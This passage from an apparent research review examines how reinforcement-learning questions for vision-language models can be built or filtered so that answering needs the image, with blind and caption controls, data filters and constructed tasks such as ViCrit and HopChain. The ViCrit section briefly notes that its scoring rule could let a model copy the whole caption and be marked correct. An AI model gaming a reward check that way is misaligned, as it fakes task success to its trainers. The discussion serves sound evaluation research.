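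Ye and colleagues generated 720 pairs of scenes with 8 or 12 points. In a third of the pairs, the target moves, as K8 does. In another third, a different point becomes the target. In the rest, the picture changes but the answer doesn't. Each picture came with two questions, one about the target's coordinate and one about its label, for a total of 2,880 prompts.

### What the 7B model learned

The main test used new scenes with 20 points, more than in any training scene. Accuracy on questions that gave only the relation rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and 87.5% after 100. The total gain was 45 percentage points (95% interval 36.5 to 54), and a run with another random seed reached 89.5%. Accuracy also rose on easier versions of the questions that the model had never trained on, from 61% to 89% when an arrow marked the point and from 62% to 95% when the question named it.

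The training reward did not track this progress well. It passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on new scenes with 12 and 20 points kept rising until step 75. One pass through the training questions took 12 steps, so part of the high reward may have come from the model seeing the same questions again.

The next table compares versions of the training after 30 steps, averaged over the random seeds. All tests used real images without captions.

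| Training | Seeds | Relation only, 20 points | Pairs with a named point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.5% | 76.8% |
| Real images | 4 | 74.6% | 91.3% |
| Gray canvases | 4 | 39.3% | 77.2% |
| Real images with captions | 3 | 54.5% | 81.1% |
| Real images, questions that name the point | 3 | 70.7% | 92.8% |

Blind training slightly lowered accuracy on the relation-only questions in every seed. Training with real images led to accuracy 35.4 points higher on average than blind training (95% interval across seeds 32.3 to 38.4). On geometry problems, by contrast, blind training had produced 78% of the 7B model's normal gain.

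The blind runs earned almost no accuracy reward, so they can't show what a model learns from successful practice that doesn't require looking at the image. The runs with captions, described earlier, are a better test because they earned nearly the full reward. They gained only 12 points, compared with the normal 32. Some of those 12 points may have come from the images, because the captions didn't answer every question. General practice with this kind of question therefore probably explains at most about a third of the normal gain.

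The last row of the table shows that the training questions don't have to match the test questions exactly. The models in that row practised reading the coordinates of named points and, separately, naming the point that fits a relation, and they could then combine the two steps. Their accuracy was 4.2 points below that of the relation-only runs with the same seeds (interval for the gap: −2.7 to 11.0).

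### Limits of the coordinate experiment

The skill carried over less well to other kinds of pictures and questions. On marked plots in a different visual style, pair accuracy rose from 67.3% to 70.7% in one 100-step run and 72.7% in another. The researchers also tested questions about which point is nearest to another, which the training set did not include. After 30 steps, the model solved 33 of 80 pairs with five points, up from 19, but only 28 with twenty points, up from 22. This test had no blind control.

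A second constructed training set of 3,000 pairs was less successful. In four configurations, it improved models' ability to read marked values by 15 to 23 points but did not improve their ability to locate named points. So even questions that need the image can fail to teach the intended visual step. Ye and colleagues also trained only Qwen2.5-VL models, and name natural images as the next test of their rule.

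### Mixing constructed and ordinary questions

Training only on coordinate plots could damage other skills, so Ye and colleagues also mixed the new questions with ordinary ones from ViRL39K. Every run started from the same 7B model and lasted 30 steps of 240 prompts each. The first column of results comes from a different set of 20-point scenes, on which the model scored 47.0% before this training.

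| Share of constructed questions | Relation only, 20 points | ViRL39K | MathVista | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained) | 47.0% | 50.9% | 68.2% | 53.6% |
| None | 46.0% | 54.8% | – | – |
| One third | 74.5% | 51.9% | 69.6% | 54.7% |
| Two thirds | 74.0% | 52.2% | – | – |
| All | 80.0% | 41.9% | 53.2% | 45.7% |

When one third of the training questions were constructed, the model gained 27.5 points on the coordinate test, 83% of the gain from training on constructed questions alone. It also kept its accuracy on the ordinary benchmarks, but its ViRL39K score rose by only 1.0 point, compared with 3.9 points after training on ordinary questions alone.

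Training on constructed questions alone lowered all three ordinary scores. On ViRL39K, the loss was mostly on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 64.0% to 32.5%. The answer to a constructed question is always a number or a point's label, so the model may have stopped giving option letters. If so, part of the loss comes from answer format, and adding a few multiple-choice questions to the training set might prevent that part.

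Each mixture had only one run. Four runs trained only on constructed questions, each with a different seed, differed by only 3 points on a similar test, so one run is enough to establish the 28.5-point difference between using no constructed questions and using one third. The two mixtures scored almost the same, so one run of each is not enough to rank them.

The mixtures also don't isolate the effect of needing the image. The average Δq of the training questions rose from 0.126 with ordinary questions to 0.165 with one third constructed, 0.199 with two thirds and 0.249 with constructed questions alone. Accuracy improved greatly with the first increase but didn't improve with the second, which was nearly as large. Practice on coordinate plots of any kind could explain this pattern. The blank-image and caption controls are better evidence for the rule because they keep the scenes and questions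 the same.

### Selecting questions from existing data

Researchers can apply the first half of the rule to natural images by discarding questions that a model can answer from the text alone. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this with 263,071 questions about videos and images. They gave GPT-5-mini each question without its visuals and kept the 69.1% it answered wrongly. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 700 steps with a version of GRPO.

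Training on the filtered data produced scores up to 6.2 points higher than training on the full dataset. The improvement over the untrained model was smaller. With 16 frames per video, average accuracy on three video benchmarks rose from 54.6% to 56.8% overall, and from 42.9% to 45.2% on the questions that needed the video.

The filter makes two kinds of error. GPT-5-mini can guess right on a four-option question a quarter of the time, so the filter discards some questions that do need the video. It also keeps some that don't, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B could answer 15% of the retained questions without the visuals. Filtering probably also makes the remaining questions harder, which might help for reasons unrelated to vision. A comparison with equally hard questions that can be answered from the text would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of needing the video.

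Checking questions one at a time also doesn't remove patterns that span many questions. This may be why blind training still worked so well on the physics questions that Xiang and colleagues had filtered with GPT-5-mini.

Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, use a finer measure, though for supervised fine-tuning. They compute how well the model predicts the reference response with and without the image:

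score = loss without the image − loss with the image

A positive score means that the image helps, and a negative one often indicates a wrong annotation, such as a question about a woman who isn't in the picture. The selection method groups the questions by topic, discards those with scores of zero or below, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in each group. Without the grouping, it favours some types of task, and results were about 3 points worse.

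Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on a selected 15% of a 665,000-example dataset, reached 103.8% of its full-data performance, averaged over ten benchmarks, and the 7B model reached 104.0%. With random selections of the same size, the models reached 98.8% and 98.7%. The choice of examples therefore mattered, but benchmark averages don't show whether the models became better at using images.

This score would need a second filter before reinforcement learning. If the probability of a one-token answer is 0.50 with the image and 0.05 without it, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. The score is the same if the probabilities are 0.010 and 0.001, but then the model would almost never earn the accuracy reward. Δq distinguishes the two cases because it is 0.45 in the first and 0.009 in the second.

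A question can also fail in the opposite way, when the picture alone suggests the answer. *Does the Question Really Matter?* (2026) selects supervised examples that require both the picture and the question. Its models trained on 10% and 15% of another dataset scored 3.5% and 4.8% higher, respectively, than those trained on all of it.

### Building questions from photographs

Another approach is to turn photographs into tasks with checkable answers. *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes captions of about 200 words, uses GPT-4 to change one phrase in each so that it no longer matches the picture, and rewards the model for finding that phrase. GRPO training on this task raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on eight general benchmarks from 50.6% to 53.0%. The share of the model's own captions that mentioned objects not in the picture fell from 28.0% to 25.2%.

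The task may not always require the picture. If a caption refers to a dog in one sentence and a fox in the next, the text alone reveals the error. Ye and colleagues point out that ViCrit has no matched blind training run, which would show how much a model can learn from such contradictions. The scoring rule also accepts extra words copied from the caption around the false phrase. Unless there is a limit on these words, a model could copy the entire caption and be marked correct every time.

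ViCrit also improved some visual skills at the expense of others. On a 607-question test of the same task, the 7B model's overall accuracy rose from 21.9% to 35.6%, but its accuracy on errors about text in the image fell from 45.6% to 21.5%, a loss of about 19 correct answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the training data.

Two related methods work without planted errors. *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (2025) rewards a model for restoring the order of shuffled pieces of images, videos or 3D data, and reports gains in all three areas. *MMRPT* (2025) hides caption words that should be hard to recover without the picture. To choose them, it finds sentences with strong attention to the image, then uses a text-only language model to pick out the words that need visual evidence.

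HopChain, by Wang and colleagues, makes guessing harder by chaining several visual steps in one question. In one example, the model has to count the eyes on a toy sheep and a doll, count the letters in a printed word, check a background for text, and combine the results into a single number. The researchers keep a question only if four annotators independently reach the same answer.

Suppose a question asks for a number that depends on four details in an image. A model that looks at the image reads each detail correctly 80% of the time, while a model that guesses gets each one right half the time. The model that looks gets all four right, and so gives the correct number, in 41% of attempts, compared with 6% for the guesser. If the question depended on only one detail, the guesser would earn more than half as much reward as the model that looks.

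Adding these questions to mathematics data improved scores on 20 of 24 benchmarks for models with 35 and 397 billion parameters. To test whether the chains mattered, Wang and colleagues shortened them for the 35B model. The average on five benchmarks was 70.4% with full chains, 66.7% with the second half of each chain and 64.3% with only the last step. The published scores for training without any of these questions average 68.5% on the same benchmarks, so the shortened versions may have lowered performance even though they still asked about the picture. Shortening could also have removed details needed to identify the right objects.

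The experiments did not include small models, for which long chains could be too hard. A model that reads each detail correctly 60% of the time would solve a six-step chain in about 5% of attempts, and 79% of its groups of five attempts would contain no correct answer. *Act Wisely* (2026) describes a filter for this problem that samples eight responses to each prompt and keeps only prompts with both right and wrong responses. The filter would discard about two thirds of those six-step questions. It would also keep almost every question the model can guess correctly half the time from the text, so it needs to be combined with a test of whether the image is necessary.
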